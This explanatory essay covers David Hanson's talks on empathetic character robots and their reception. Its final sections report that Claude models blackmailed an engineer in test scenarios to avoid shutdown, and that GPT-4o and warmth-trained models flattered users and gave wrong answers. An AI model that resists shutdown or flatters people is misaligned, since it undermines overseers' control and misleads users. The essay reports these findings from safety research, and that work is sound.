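# David Hanson's public talks on robots with emotion and empathy, from TED in 2009 to the AGI conferences

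## Who David Hanson is and the ideas his talks assume

David Hanson, born in Dallas, Texas, in 1969, is an American roboticist and sculptor who builds robots with lifelike human faces. He founded Hanson Robotics, and since 2009 he has argued in public talks that machines should learn empathy and good character before they surpass people in intelligence. He gave the first talk, which lasted five minutes, at the TED conference that year, and later ones at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and at conferences on artificial general intelligence. He used his robots as evidence for his argument.

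### From art school to Hanson Robotics

Hanson came to robotics through art. Ferber (2003) recounts in *The Man Who Mistook His Girlfriend For A Robot*, a Popular Science profile, that Hanson studied physics for two years at the University of North Texas, lost his financial aid when his grades fell, and won a place at the Rhode Island School of Design in 1992. His degree there was in film, animation and video, but he also took a class in artificial intelligence at nearby Brown University. In 1995 he built a self-portrait, a humanoid head on a five-foot stalk that rolled from room to room while a remote human operator used it to chat with people.

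After graduating, he worked as a sculptor, first for a small firm in New Orleans and then for Disney. A speaker biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists him as both a sculptor and a technical consultant at Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks. Hanson moved into research through Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who was developing plastics that could serve as artificial muscles. In 2002 Bar-Cohen sent him a model of a human skull and gave him a week to turn it into a robot head for a presentation to NASA managers.

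By then Hanson was a graduate student in interactive arts and engineering at the University of Texas at Dallas. In a *Q&A* with the campus newspaper, The Mercury, he later said he had chosen the programme for its flexibility and had done the materials science and mechanical design outside his courses. He received his doctorate in spring 2007, according to Ford's *Genius Machines* (2013).

Hanson had founded Hanson Robotics by 2005, although some biographies give the date as 2007 and others as 2013. *Upending the Uncanny Valley* (2005), by Hanson, Olney and colleagues, lists "Hanson Robotics Inc" at a Dallas address. In October 2006 the company won $1.5 million from a Texas state technology fund, as nadin.ws reported in *Hanson Robotics Receives Grant* (2006). The 2013 date probably comes from the company's move to Hong Kong that year.

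The moral theme of the talks also predates them. In February 2003, six years before TED, Hanson had little more to show than a face on a wooden board. When someone at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that month asked for his ultimate goal, he answered that it was a compassionate robot, a peer and a friend. Ferber printed the reply that September.

### How the robot heads work

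Hanson built K-Bot, a robotic head modelled on his girlfriend and lab assistant, from $400 worth of parts. It shows the basic design of his robots. The head has 24 servomotors, small motors that turn to a commanded position, under its skin. Each motor pulls on the skin through nylon fishing line fixed to an anchor point. Hanson placed the anchors by studying anatomy and the work of Paul Ekman, a psychologist who catalogued the muscle combinations behind facial expressions. To produce a frown, the software drives the motors that stand in for the frowning muscles.

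The skin was the hard part. In Reactor's extract from *How to Build an Android* (2012), David Dufty, who worked at the University of Memphis during one of Hanson's later projects, explains why. Ordinary rubber stretches but hardly compresses. A rubber face as thick as human skin needs large, heavy motors to move it, while a thinner one looks less real and tears easily. Hanson developed Frubber, a porous elastic material that folds and bunches as well as stretches, so small motors can move it. He and his girlfriend tried 970 combinations of ingredients in their bathroom before settling on a formula.

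Hanson and colleagues put the power consumption of such a robot at 10 watts, compared with as much as 3.7 kilowatts for the Repliee androids of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The comparison somewhat overstates Frubber's advantage, since Repliee is a whole figure driven by compressed air and Hanson's machines were mostly heads. Still, a 10-watt face can go on a walking robot without a cable, unlike one that depends on an external compressor.

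Cameras in the robot's eyes feed software that finds a human face and tracks its features, so the robot can turn its gaze towards the person or copy the expression. Dufty compares K-Bot to a three-dimensional mirror for emotions. The comparison is useful because "empathy" can mean several things. A robot that copies a smile combines emotion recognition (software that infers a feeling from outward signs) with emotional display (expressions that people read as feeling), but it need not share the feeling or care about the person.

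The robots' conversational skills were far less advanced than their faces. Hertz, the head that followed K-Bot, could track a visitor who did not move too fast, but it often answered with a blank look and "What did you say?", according to *Designer trying to give robots the human touch*, a February 2004 Associated Press story in the Southeast Missourian.

### The Philip K. Dick android

Hanson's most ambitious attempt to close that gap was an android of Philip K. Dick, the science-fiction writer who often wrote novels about how to tell a person from a machine. Hanson built the head in 2005. Andrew Olney, a doctoral student at Memphis, led the work on the language software. Hanson, Olney and their collaborators described the system in the 2005 paper.

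The android was an early example of what Hanson calls a character robot, a machine built as a personality, with an expressive face, conversation and a story of its own. The team loaded it with Dick's own words, drawn from 14 of his most important works, four volumes of letters, four biographies containing interviews, and 15 further interviews, speeches and short stories. They processed the text with latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that builds a table of which words occur in which passages. The method then compresses the table so that each word and passage becomes a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in space. Passages on related subjects end up with vectors that point in similar directions, even when they share few words.

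A question then went through these steps:

1. Speech-recognition software turned the visitor's words into text, and the system converted the text into a vector.
2. If the vector was very short, meaning that the question contained little the system could match, a conventional chatbot replied.
3. Otherwise the system retrieved 20 answers that Dick had given in real interviews. It chose them by the cosine of the angle between vectors, cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|), which is 1 when question q and stored text r point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.
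4. It scored these and other candidate replies, estimated the probability that each would be acceptable, and picked the highest.
5. If the chosen reply seemed unlikely to be the end of a turn in conversation, the system extended it.

A synthetic voice spoke the result while the motors moved the lips in time.

The android won first place in the 2005 open interaction competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The procedure did not, however, require the machine to have opinions or feelings. When a reply was witty or sad, the wit or sadness was Dick's, and the achievement was finding a passage that fitted. Hanson and his colleagues wrote of simulating Dick's "complete conversational persona", but in their slides they aimed for only "just enough" of his knowledge. Dufty, who watched the project closely, thought that the head did more than the artificial intelligence to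 make the android seem human. In December 2005, on his way to show the head at Google, Hanson left it in an overhead locker on a flight to Las Vegas, and nobody has found it since.

### Einstein on a walking body

Albert HUBO, the other robot that matters here, combined a Hanson-built head of Albert Einstein with the body of Hubo, a walking humanoid from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). Hanson had already put a female face, Eva, on the same kind of body at a technology fair earlier in 2005. The Einstein version debuted that November at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. On its *Albert HUBO* page, Hanson Robotics connects this robot with the 2009 TED demonstration of expression-copying.

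The Korean engineers suggested that Einstein might be the first robot with an expressive human face on a walking two-legged body. They also explain, in *Control hardware integration of a biped humanoid robot with an android head* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2008), that the head and body were two independent systems with separate computers. The design gave no reason to assume one mind behind both, though a spectator who saw Einstein walk and smile would naturally do so.

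### The uncanny valley

Most roboticists of the time thought Hanson should not build such faces. Their reason was the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that figures that look almost human cause unease. Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, proposed it in a Japanese journal in 1970, and the authorised English translation is Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. The English name comes from a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt, as Kageki (2012) notes in *An Uncanny Mind*.

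Mori imagined a graph with human likeness along the bottom and affinity up the side. Affinity rises from industrial robots to toy robots, falls below zero just short of full likeness, then rises again to a healthy person. His main example was a prosthetic hand that passes for real until someone shakes it and feels how cold and limp it is. Movement makes the drop steeper. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, at moderate likeness, and not risk trying for the second.

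Hanson thought this was bad science and told Ferber so. He had a point about the evidence, since Mori's essay gave examples but no measurements. Hanson and colleagues therefore ran two web surveys. In the first, people watched videos of two Hanson robots. 73% found both appealing, 85% called them lively and nobody reported being disturbed by human-looking robots. The second survey showed six images running from cartoonish to realistic. Acceptability was 81% for each of the first three, then 70%, 75% and 72%. Hanson's team concluded that there is no inherent valley, and that good design can make any degree of realism engaging.

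The surveys do not settle the matter. The paper doesn't report how many people responded or how the team found them. Respondents watched on a screen, whereas Mori's examples depend on being close enough to touch. Someone can also find a face "acceptable" and still find it eerie. Even in these results, the more realistic images did slightly worse, although the drop was far smaller than the one Mori drew.

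Other specialists were split. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, whose robot Kismet had a deliberately cartoonish face, had warned Hanson against realism in 2002. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Afraid of the Uncanny Valley?*, she also called the uncanny valley a conjecture without detailed scientific evidence. Hanson said in the same article that people get used to his robots within minutes. Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University had told the Associated Press nearly the opposite, that people lose their suspension of disbelief once they spend time with a realistic robot, because it doesn't behave as realistically as it looks.

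Simmons's objection seems the more serious one for Hanson's purposes. As people get used to the face, they may stop disliking it, but they will also notice that there is no mind behind it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took much the same view in the Southeast Missourian's story. He considered Hanson's work significant but expected less realistic robots to do better until machines reached human-level intelligence, which he predicted would happen around 2029.

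### The singularity, AGI and friendly AI

Kurzweil's date is one of a wider set of expectations that Hanson's later audiences more or less took for granted. The singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines exceed human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay.

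In notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) stood by his original forecast, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named several routes to it, including artificial intelligence, enhanced human minds, and networks of people and computers. He also maintained that the world afterwards would be beyond human understanding. Anyone who accepts that has reason to worry about the character of machines early, since people may have little influence later.

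Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The researcher Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised it a few years later to distinguish this aim from building programs that do one job, such as playing chess. Hanson's robots of the period combined single-task programs, with one to find faces, another to recognise speech and a third to retrieve text.

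Friendly AI is advanced AI whose goals reliably favour human good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, introduced the term around 2000 and set it out at length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The name is misleading because it refers to the AI's goals rather than its manner, so a robot with a charming smile could still pursue goals that harm people. Yudkowsky warned repeatedly against assuming that an artificial mind would have human motives merely because people find it easy to imagine them there, a warning that is awkward for Hanson, a sculptor who gives machines human faces.

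### The circle Hanson later addressed

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute at first hoped to bring the singularity about sooner, but within a few years its main concern was safety. It wanted a theory of how to give a machine stable, beneficial goals before anyone built a machine powerful enough to need them. From 2006 it held the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference whose speakers' views ranged well beyond the institute's own. An audience there would want to know what a robot's warmth has to do with its goals.

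The researchers around Goertzel were more eager to build AGI. In 2008 Goertzel started OpenCog, an open-source project to combine several kinds of reasoning and learning in one system. That March the first full AGI conference met at the University of Memphis, in the FedEx Institute of Technology, which Olney had given as his address on the android paper. Many in this group expected a general intelligence to learn as a child does, through experience and teaching, and a robot with a face that people enjoy talking to would clearly be useful for that. Goertzel, who later worked with Hanson, was also the Singularity Institute's director of research for a time, so the two camps overlapped.

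Humanity+ had broader aims. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, and it took its present name ten years later. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities, and they saw AI as one way to do so, alongside medicine and genetic engineering. In their declaration, they support the well-being of all sentient beings, explicitly including artificial minds.

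## The 2009 TED talk and its argument for empathy in machines

Hanson gave his TED talk in Long Beach, California, in February 2009, with a robotic head of Albert Einstein beside him. TED published the video as *Robots that "show emotion"* (2009). He spent most of the five-minute talk introducing his robots and their technology. He argued for empathy in only a few sentences, right after demonstrating how the Einstein head copied his expressions.

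### What Hanson told the audience

Hanson introduced himself as someone who builds "robots with character". He said they were already characters and would "eventually come to empathize with you". They could see faces, make eye contact, show a full range of expressions and understand speech. They were also beginning to model how a person feels and build a relationship with them.

He then showed film of the Einstein head on its walking Hubo body and said his goal was "to achieve sentience in machines, and not just sentience, but empathy". Philosophers usually use "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. Hanson defined neither word, which left both open to interpretation. The talk's Japanese subtitles, for example, describe the aim as machines that can respond to feelings as well as understand them. This is a less demanding goal than the English describes,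 because a machine might do that without feeling anything, and it is closer to what the audience saw next.

After the robot copied his smile and frown, Hanson said that this kind of perception was very important if machines were to become empathetic. He said that machines were becoming "devastatingly capable" of killing, that they had no place for empathy, and that billions of dollars were being spent on them. He argued that character robots could "plant the seed" for machines that do have empathy, and that if those machines one day reached or passed human intelligence, this could be "the seeds of hope for our future".

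Hanson spent the rest of the talk on other projects. He had made 20 robots in eight years, including one that remembered where several people were in a room and looked from one to another. When a robot perceives people and has a natural face, he said, "you start to believe that it's alive and aware". He called the Philip K. Dick android spooky because its replies sounded as though it understood people, and he ended with a cheap companion robot for children. These remarks are about the impression a robot makes, whereas his stated goal was about what goes on inside it, and he did not comment on the difference.

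### How the Einstein head copied a smile

Hanson plugged in the head, smiled at it and got a laugh. He frowned, remarked that he was "heavily backlit", and carried on to a sad face. HotHardware's *Robotic Einstein Head Has Empathy, Creepy Smile* and *It's All Relative* (2009), a news release from the University of California, San Diego, give most of the technical details. The process ran roughly as follows:

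1. Two cameras in the robot's eye sockets filmed the person in front of it.
2. Software from the university's Machine Perception Laboratory found the face and tracked 13 parameters, such as a blink, a raised eyebrow or a wrinkled nose.
3. The software matched these movements to an expression of happiness, sadness, anger, fear or confusion. The laboratory had derived its algorithms from more than one million facial images.
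4. The Character Engine, Hanson's control software, set the robot's face to the matching expression.
5. Motors pulled the skin into shape. A smile needed 17 of the head's 31 motors (HotHardware counts 32).

The laboratory's recognition systems use Paul Ekman's Facial Action Coding System, according to Expo21XX's *Fine designed robotic faces could make realistic*. The coding system breaks every expression into "action units", the movements of single muscles or small muscle groups. Software can then detect a person's smile as a pattern of measurable movements, which motors can reproduce in another face.

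The Character Engine also handled conversation. A programmer used it to write the robot's persona, and in demonstration mode the robot might introduce itself and offer to guess a visitor's age and gender. Hanson had told Design News (2007) that choosing expressions in real time took thousands of rules and algorithms and a library of fixed expressions, and that he wrote the rules partly from intuition. *Brain Power*, in Computer Graphics World, reports that he had coded all the rules for interactive animation by hand in an earlier version. The robot therefore probably returned a smile because someone had programmed it to.

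Setting the head's motors by hand took experts hours, so later in 2009 the laboratory's researchers had the robot watch its own face in a mirror and learn which motor movements produced which expressions. UC San Diego acknowledged that some of the expressions were still awkward, possibly because the model was too simple to capture how facial muscles and skin affect one another. This kind of learning teaches a robot how to smile but doesn't give it a reason to smile.

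The demonstration was thin evidence. The team had connected the software to the head only two weeks before TED. One man made a few exaggerated faces and named each one aloud, and nobody published a count of hits and misses. The university's researchers made more modest claims for the robot than Hanson did. Javier Movellan, who led the laboratory, called it a scientific instrument for studying how people and robots interact. Nicholas Butko, a graduate student who went to TED with Hanson, said the aim was to give computers "basic perceptual capabilities".

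### The argument in steps

Set out in full, Hanson's reasoning looks like this:

1. Machines may one day match or exceed human intelligence.
2. Much of the money now goes into machines that kill, which have no empathy.
3. Highly intelligent machines with empathy would use their abilities for people's good, while those without it could do terrible harm.
4. Robots that recognise and respond to emotion can grow into machines with real empathy.
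5. People should therefore develop such robots now, before machines reach human-level intelligence.

On stage, Hanson said little about the link between empathy and good behaviour, but in the university's release he said he wanted an "infrastructure of compassion and empathy" in place first, so that intelligent machines would work for civilisation and not undermine it. He also thought a complete robot mind might be ten years away if things went really well and the effort matched the scale of the Apollo programme. No such mind existed in 2019, but his argument requires only that such machines are possible and that preparing for them takes time.

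The point about weapons makes the matter sound urgent, but it does little to show how empathy in machines would help. Armies choose weapons for what the weapons can do, and a friendly robot in somebody's living room won't change that choice. Empathy research could help if its results were used in the dangerous systems, or if empathetic machines became strong enough to protect people from those systems. Hanson didn't say which he had in mind.

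Empathy alone also probably wouldn't make a powerful machine safe. A person who feels strongly for one victim can be unfair to everybody else, and a powerful machine would affect millions of people whose faces it never sees. It would need some sense of fairness too. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that recognising emotion can grow into real empathy, because the word "empathy" covers several different abilities.

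### Recognising, displaying, sharing and caring

- **Recognising** a feeling is what the Einstein head did when it read a handful of expressions.
- **Displaying** a feeling is what the head did when it smiled back. A recent example is a humanoid that can cry during an emotional conversation, which Vătu (2026), in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)*, describes.
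- **Sharing** a feeling means having it oneself because someone else has it, as when a friend's grief makes a person sad.
- **Caring** about a feeling means wanting the other person to be well for their own sake, and acting accordingly.

A swindler selling a worthless investment to a widow sees doubt on her face and drops the subject. He talks tearfully about his late mother, and when her face softens he brings out the contract. He recognises her feelings expertly and his own show of emotion is flawless, but he doesn't care what happens to her. Getting better at reading faces would make him, or a machine with the same goal, more dangerous.

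Sharing a feeling doesn't guarantee care either. Someone who finds another person's distress painful may help or may leave the room. A doctor who is bad with people can fail to notice that a patient is frightened and still work all night to save her. Safety depends mostly on what the doctor, or the machine, is trying to achieve.

In *robots will kill you as human as human*, a column sympathetic to Hanson, Macdonald (2009) came close to this problem by comparing a machine with near-human cognition and no emotion to a sociopath. The comparison fits Hanson's fear but counts against his remedy, because sociopaths are frightening for their lack of concern for other people, and recognising smiles would not cure that.

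Companies could exploit the same gap without building anything that looks human. Hackaday's *Emotional Hazards That Lurk Far From The Uncanny Valley* gives the example of the Amazon Echo, a talking speaker that is also a sales terminal. People had begun to treat its assistant, Alexa, as a trusted adviser at home, and might not notice if Amazon started profiting from that trust.

Hanson's best reply is that recognition is a necessary first step. He told the TED audience that perceiving emotion was "very important" for empathy but did not claim it was enough, and he spoke of seeds and of what robots would "eventually" do. A machine that can't tell when it is hurting someone will hurt people by accident, however good its goals are. That is a fair defence of the research, but recognising emotion can equally be a first step towards manipulation, and in the talk Hanson did not propose a way to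 steer machines towards kindness instead.

Hanson's next project with the San Diego laboratory, a robot baby called Diego-san, suggests how he might have filled the gap. It was built with money from the US National Science Foundation. UC San Diego's *Machine Perception Lab Shows Robotic One-Year-Old on Video* quotes Hanson as writing that the robot would learn from people "the way that a baby hypothetically would", and that its expressions would help it form relationships. On this view, care might develop through being brought up among people. But human babies are born with social needs that make other people matter to them. A machine without similar needs could spend years in a loving family and learn only to predict what the family will do.

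### How people received the talk

The university reported that Hanson had "amazed" a crowd of 1,500. TED's page for the talk shows 1,155,149 views. An undated copy of a TED playlist, *How to live with robots*, lists 162 comments on the talk.

Hackaday gave the talk its most sympathetic notice in October 2009, in *Robot Einstein Could Save Humans From Killbot Destruction*. Hackaday summarised the empathy argument accurately, called it "not such a bad idea" and wished the talk were five times as long. One commenter doubted the happy ending ("Until they nuke us from orbit"), but readers mostly joked about Hanson's moustache and about whether the robot looked like George W. Bush.

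Macdonald's column shows how easily a viewer could overestimate the demonstration. Macdonald wrote that the Einstein robot "can form thought and take action upon it", and that emotional empathy "in its most basic of states" had already arrived in the form of recognising emotions. Nothing on stage required the robot to think in that sense, but Hanson's wording and the robot's well-timed smile encouraged that conclusion.

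Other writers focused more on how the robot made them feel, and some found it unsettling even though its purpose was to help people and machines get along. Gizmodo's *Mad Roboticist Re-Creates Einstein's Head, This Time With More Feeling* called Hanson "obviously a genius" but his creations terrifying, and HotHardware found the head slightly disturbing.

### The dispute over the uncanny valley

Hanson had heard for years that realistic robot faces are creepy. In 2007 he told Design News that he "completely" rejected this view, because people are naturally attracted to faces. Aaron Edsinger, a robot builder at MIT, said in the same article that many roboticists avoided human likeness on purpose, but that Hanson's attention to detail made it work. By the time of TED, Hanson was more cautious and described creepiness as a question that the Einstein robot might help to answer. He compared an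 odd-looking robot to a person with spinach in their teeth, which is distracting, but people can get past it and have a proper conversation.

Hanson's own evidence was still the two web surveys of 2005, in which most respondents accepted his robots. He and his colleagues used them to propose the "Path of Engagement" as a replacement for Mori's theory. The new theory holds that people become more sensitive as a face becomes more realistic, but that a face at any level of realism can be appealing or disturbing. This is very hard to refute, because if a realistic face repels people, the theory's defenders can always blame the design.

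Hiroshi Ishiguro and his collaborator Christoph Bartneck had nearly the opposite complaint about the uncanny valley. After an experiment with Ishiguro's robotic double failed to confirm Mori's hypothesis, they warned that developers could use the valley as an excuse for robots that simply behaved badly, IEEE Spectrum reported. Karl MacDorman of Indiana University suspected that there were several valleys, some caused by odd combinations such as realistic skin with cartoonish eyes. More recent experiments with larger sets of robot pictures have tended to find a valley, although some very humanlike robots escape it. So Hanson was probably right that a realistic face can succeed but wrong to treat the valley as a myth.

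Hanson's team conceded in 2005 that a realistic face carries another risk, because people may expect a robot that looks human to be as clever as a human and be disappointed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the same point in the *Rodney Brooks* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argues that a robot's appearance is a promise about how well it can interact, and jokes that a robot that looks like Einstein should be as smart as Einstein. Some experimental support comes from a 2013 experiment, covered in the systematic review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), in which people perceived more mind and a better personality in a robot with a more humanlike face on its screen.

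### What happens when an expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested how a sociable robot's mistakes affect people's trust in it during face-to-face conversation. Their study, published in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, drew wide coverage in August 2026. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and murmured "uh-huh" with half of the men, and spoke the same lines without moving to the rest.

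Each man had three sessions with the robot. Each session opened with four minutes of small talk. Then the man chose the most useful of three survival items for a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his mind. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two sessions, but in the last it interrupted, went off topic, defended its choices illogically and asked the man to repeat himself.

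The researchers recorded activity in the front of the brain with a wearable light sensor, and measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in saliva. They also surveyed the men about trust and counted how often they changed a decision to match the robot's advice. Once the errors began, the robot's influence fell by more than half. When the animated robot made errors, the men showed more activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds. Their oxytocin also rose, and those with higher levels trusted the robot less. The researchers think the hormone acted as a warning signal.

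George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the animated robot, while Drexel reports that it fell sharply whether or not the robot was animated. The researchers' article supports Drexel's account. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, write that errors damaged trust and the robot's influence whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled the errors. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that expressiveness makes the loss worse. The proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin to distrust comes from exploratory analyses, and further checks that varied the order of sessions gave it only small support.

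The study is a limited test of Hanson's ideas. All the participants were men, and Pepper has a fixed plastic face, so the experiment varied the robot's manner but not its likeness to a human. It can't settle the argument about the uncanny valley, though it does bear on Hanson's belief that expressive robots would help people form relationships with machines. The animated Pepper engaged people more, as he would have predicted, but its manner couldn't make up for bad advice. *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, a study of robots without human form, supports a similar conclusion.

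The US Department of Defense paid for the Pepper study through its Air Force Office of Scientific Research, so money for killing machines and money for empathy were never quite as separate as Hanson suggested on stage.

Some loss of trust might even be welcome under Hanson's safety argument, since people should become wary of a machine that gives bad advice. But the men in the experiment grew wary because Pepper was rude and illogical. A machine with the swindler's skills would be neither, so they would not have that warning.

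## The 2010 Singularity Summit talk on lovable characters and friendly AI

At TED, Hanson had hoped that character robots would plant a seed for machines with real empathy, but he had not explained who would pay for the long development. In his talk "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I.," at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, he argued that ordinary customers would pay, because people respond to humanlike characters and would keep wanting better ones.

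Brian Wang, who runs the technology blog Next Big Future, published notes on the talk. Such notes preserve the outline of an argument better than its wording, and Wang may have left out qualifications Hanson made on stage. Hanson's talk was not among the first twelve Summit videos posted online.

### The loop from toys to superintelligence

The argument begins with everyday psychology and ends with the singularity:

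1. People respond strongly to humanlike characters.
2. An attractive face is not enough for them. They want a character that really understands them.
3. Their spending pays for better AI.
4. Better AI makes better characters, which bring in more customers and more money.
5. After many rounds, the process produces an intelligence of singularity level that is also safe.

Hanson was confident in the first step of this argument when the blogger Renee Blodgett interviewed him at the Summit on 14 August. He told her that people do want robots to look, feel and sound human, and that asking them to think otherwise would mean asking them to rewire their minds. Believers in the uncanny valley would have disagreed, but the argument requires only that many people be willing to buy such robots.

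The last step is harder to defend, because "character" has two meanings. In a film, a character is a personality that an audience can follow, and even a villain like Darth Vader can be a very successful one. A person *of* good character is honest and kind even when it is against their interests. Hanson wanted both in the same machine, but steps 1 to 4 explain only why companies would build more engaging personalities, while safety depends on moral character. The loop therefore works only if customers reliably prefer good machines to merely charming ones.

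After the interview, Blodgett imagined buying a character as a program, much as people then bought films on DVD, and loading it into a robot until she wanted a change. Her idea shows how far apart the two meanings of "character" can be. A robot that played a saint one day and a crook the next would have no moral character of its own. Its safety would depend on the underlying system, which the customer would never see.

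### The customers came, mostly for software

Zeno was Hanson's attempt to start the loop with a product. He unveiled the small boy robot in 2007, named it after his son, and hoped to sell it for $200 to $300. The price mattered because Hanson's argument depends on sales in the millions, which a research robot that costs as much as a car will never reach. The cheap version did not become a mass-market toy. A sister company, RoboKind, instead sold Zeno to researchers for thousands of dollars, and later developed a similar robot, Milo, to help children with autism practise social skills.

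Hanson was more successful at predicting demand. Millions of people now use AI with a warm, friendly persona for advice, therapy and companionship (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*). Some services, such as Replika and Character.ai, design their systems specifically for friendship and romance. By spring 2025, ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

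So people did want machines that seemed to understand them, and their money did help to pay for better ones. Most of these systems have no face, though, and many customers use them for office work or programming. Conversation mattered much more than rubber skin. That is a problem for Hanson's business but not for his theory, which depends on what customers reward and could work just as well with a chatbot.

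### Two robots for one child

Suppose a nine-year-old girl comes home furious because her best friend wouldn't let her go first in a game. She tells her companion robot that she never wants to see the friend again. One company's robot answers that the friend sounds horrible and that the girl deserves better. A rival company's robot asks what happened, then suggests that she may owe her friend an apology.

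That evening the girl will probably prefer the flattering robot, and the honest one may end up unused. If the flattering robot's maker counts minutes of use or asks her for a star rating, the flattery will score well and the engineers will build more of it into the next version.

Parents buy the robot, and many would choose the honest one over the flattering one if they could compare the two. But they mostly see a happy child. Flattery might leave her with fewer friends at twelve, and by then nobody could trace that to a toy.

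People sometimes pay for unwelcome truths. Adults pay piano teachers to point out wrong notes because they can hear their playing improve. Milo is similar, since a school or clinic buys the robot and a therapist can check whether the child's social skills improve. Hanson's loop could well work where a competent buyer can see results within a few months. It is weakest for a friend in the home, which is what he wanted Zeno to be.

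### What happened when a company trained on approval

OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this test. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

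Part of the cause was a reward signal OpenAI added for this update, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

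Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy then and sided with the users. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Customers had favoured the flattering model in the trial, and it took managers to decide that a version people liked was bad for them. A defender of Hanson could reply that the bad version lasted only a few days and that OpenAI watched user feedback, among other things, after the launch. But OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems of personality or honesty even when user trials look good, a rule it would not need if it trusted demand to select for good character.

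### Warmth can cost accuracy

The OpenAI case involved several changes at once, so it can't show what warmth does by itself. Ibrahim and her colleagues at Oxford isolated the effect of warmth in an experiment. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot, and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

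The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

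Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so warmth probably caused the damage in the warm models. The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could easily miss the change.

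All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more careful methods. The researchers do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. A machine that is both kind and truthful may therefore be possible, but developers would have to train for honesty as well as warmth. The study suggests that training for warmth alone tends to make a model less truthful.

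### Teaching character through stories

More recent research is more favorable to another part of Hanson's case, that a machine can learn to behave well by learning to be a certain character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fault in the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, earlier versions had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

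The researchers suspected that a model in this situation was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it the way science fiction usually would. So they generated stories in which AIs behave admirably. The stories often included the character's reasons and thoughts. They were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers trained models on these stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. With a large, well-built set of such texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

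Examples of good conduct also worked better when they included reasons. In a separate experiment, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very like those in the tests cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding thoughtful explanations of the AI's values to the examples cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour, whereas training on copies of the test mostly improved the model's test results.

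This is encouraging for Hanson's view that fiction and character belong in AI safety, though 19% is still nearly one case in five. It gives less support to his economic argument, because Anthropic's researchers used the stories to fix a safety problem, not to please buyers.

The models also did not fully adopt the new character, a difficulty that Blodgett's interchangeable characters in some ways describe. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked "what do you think?"

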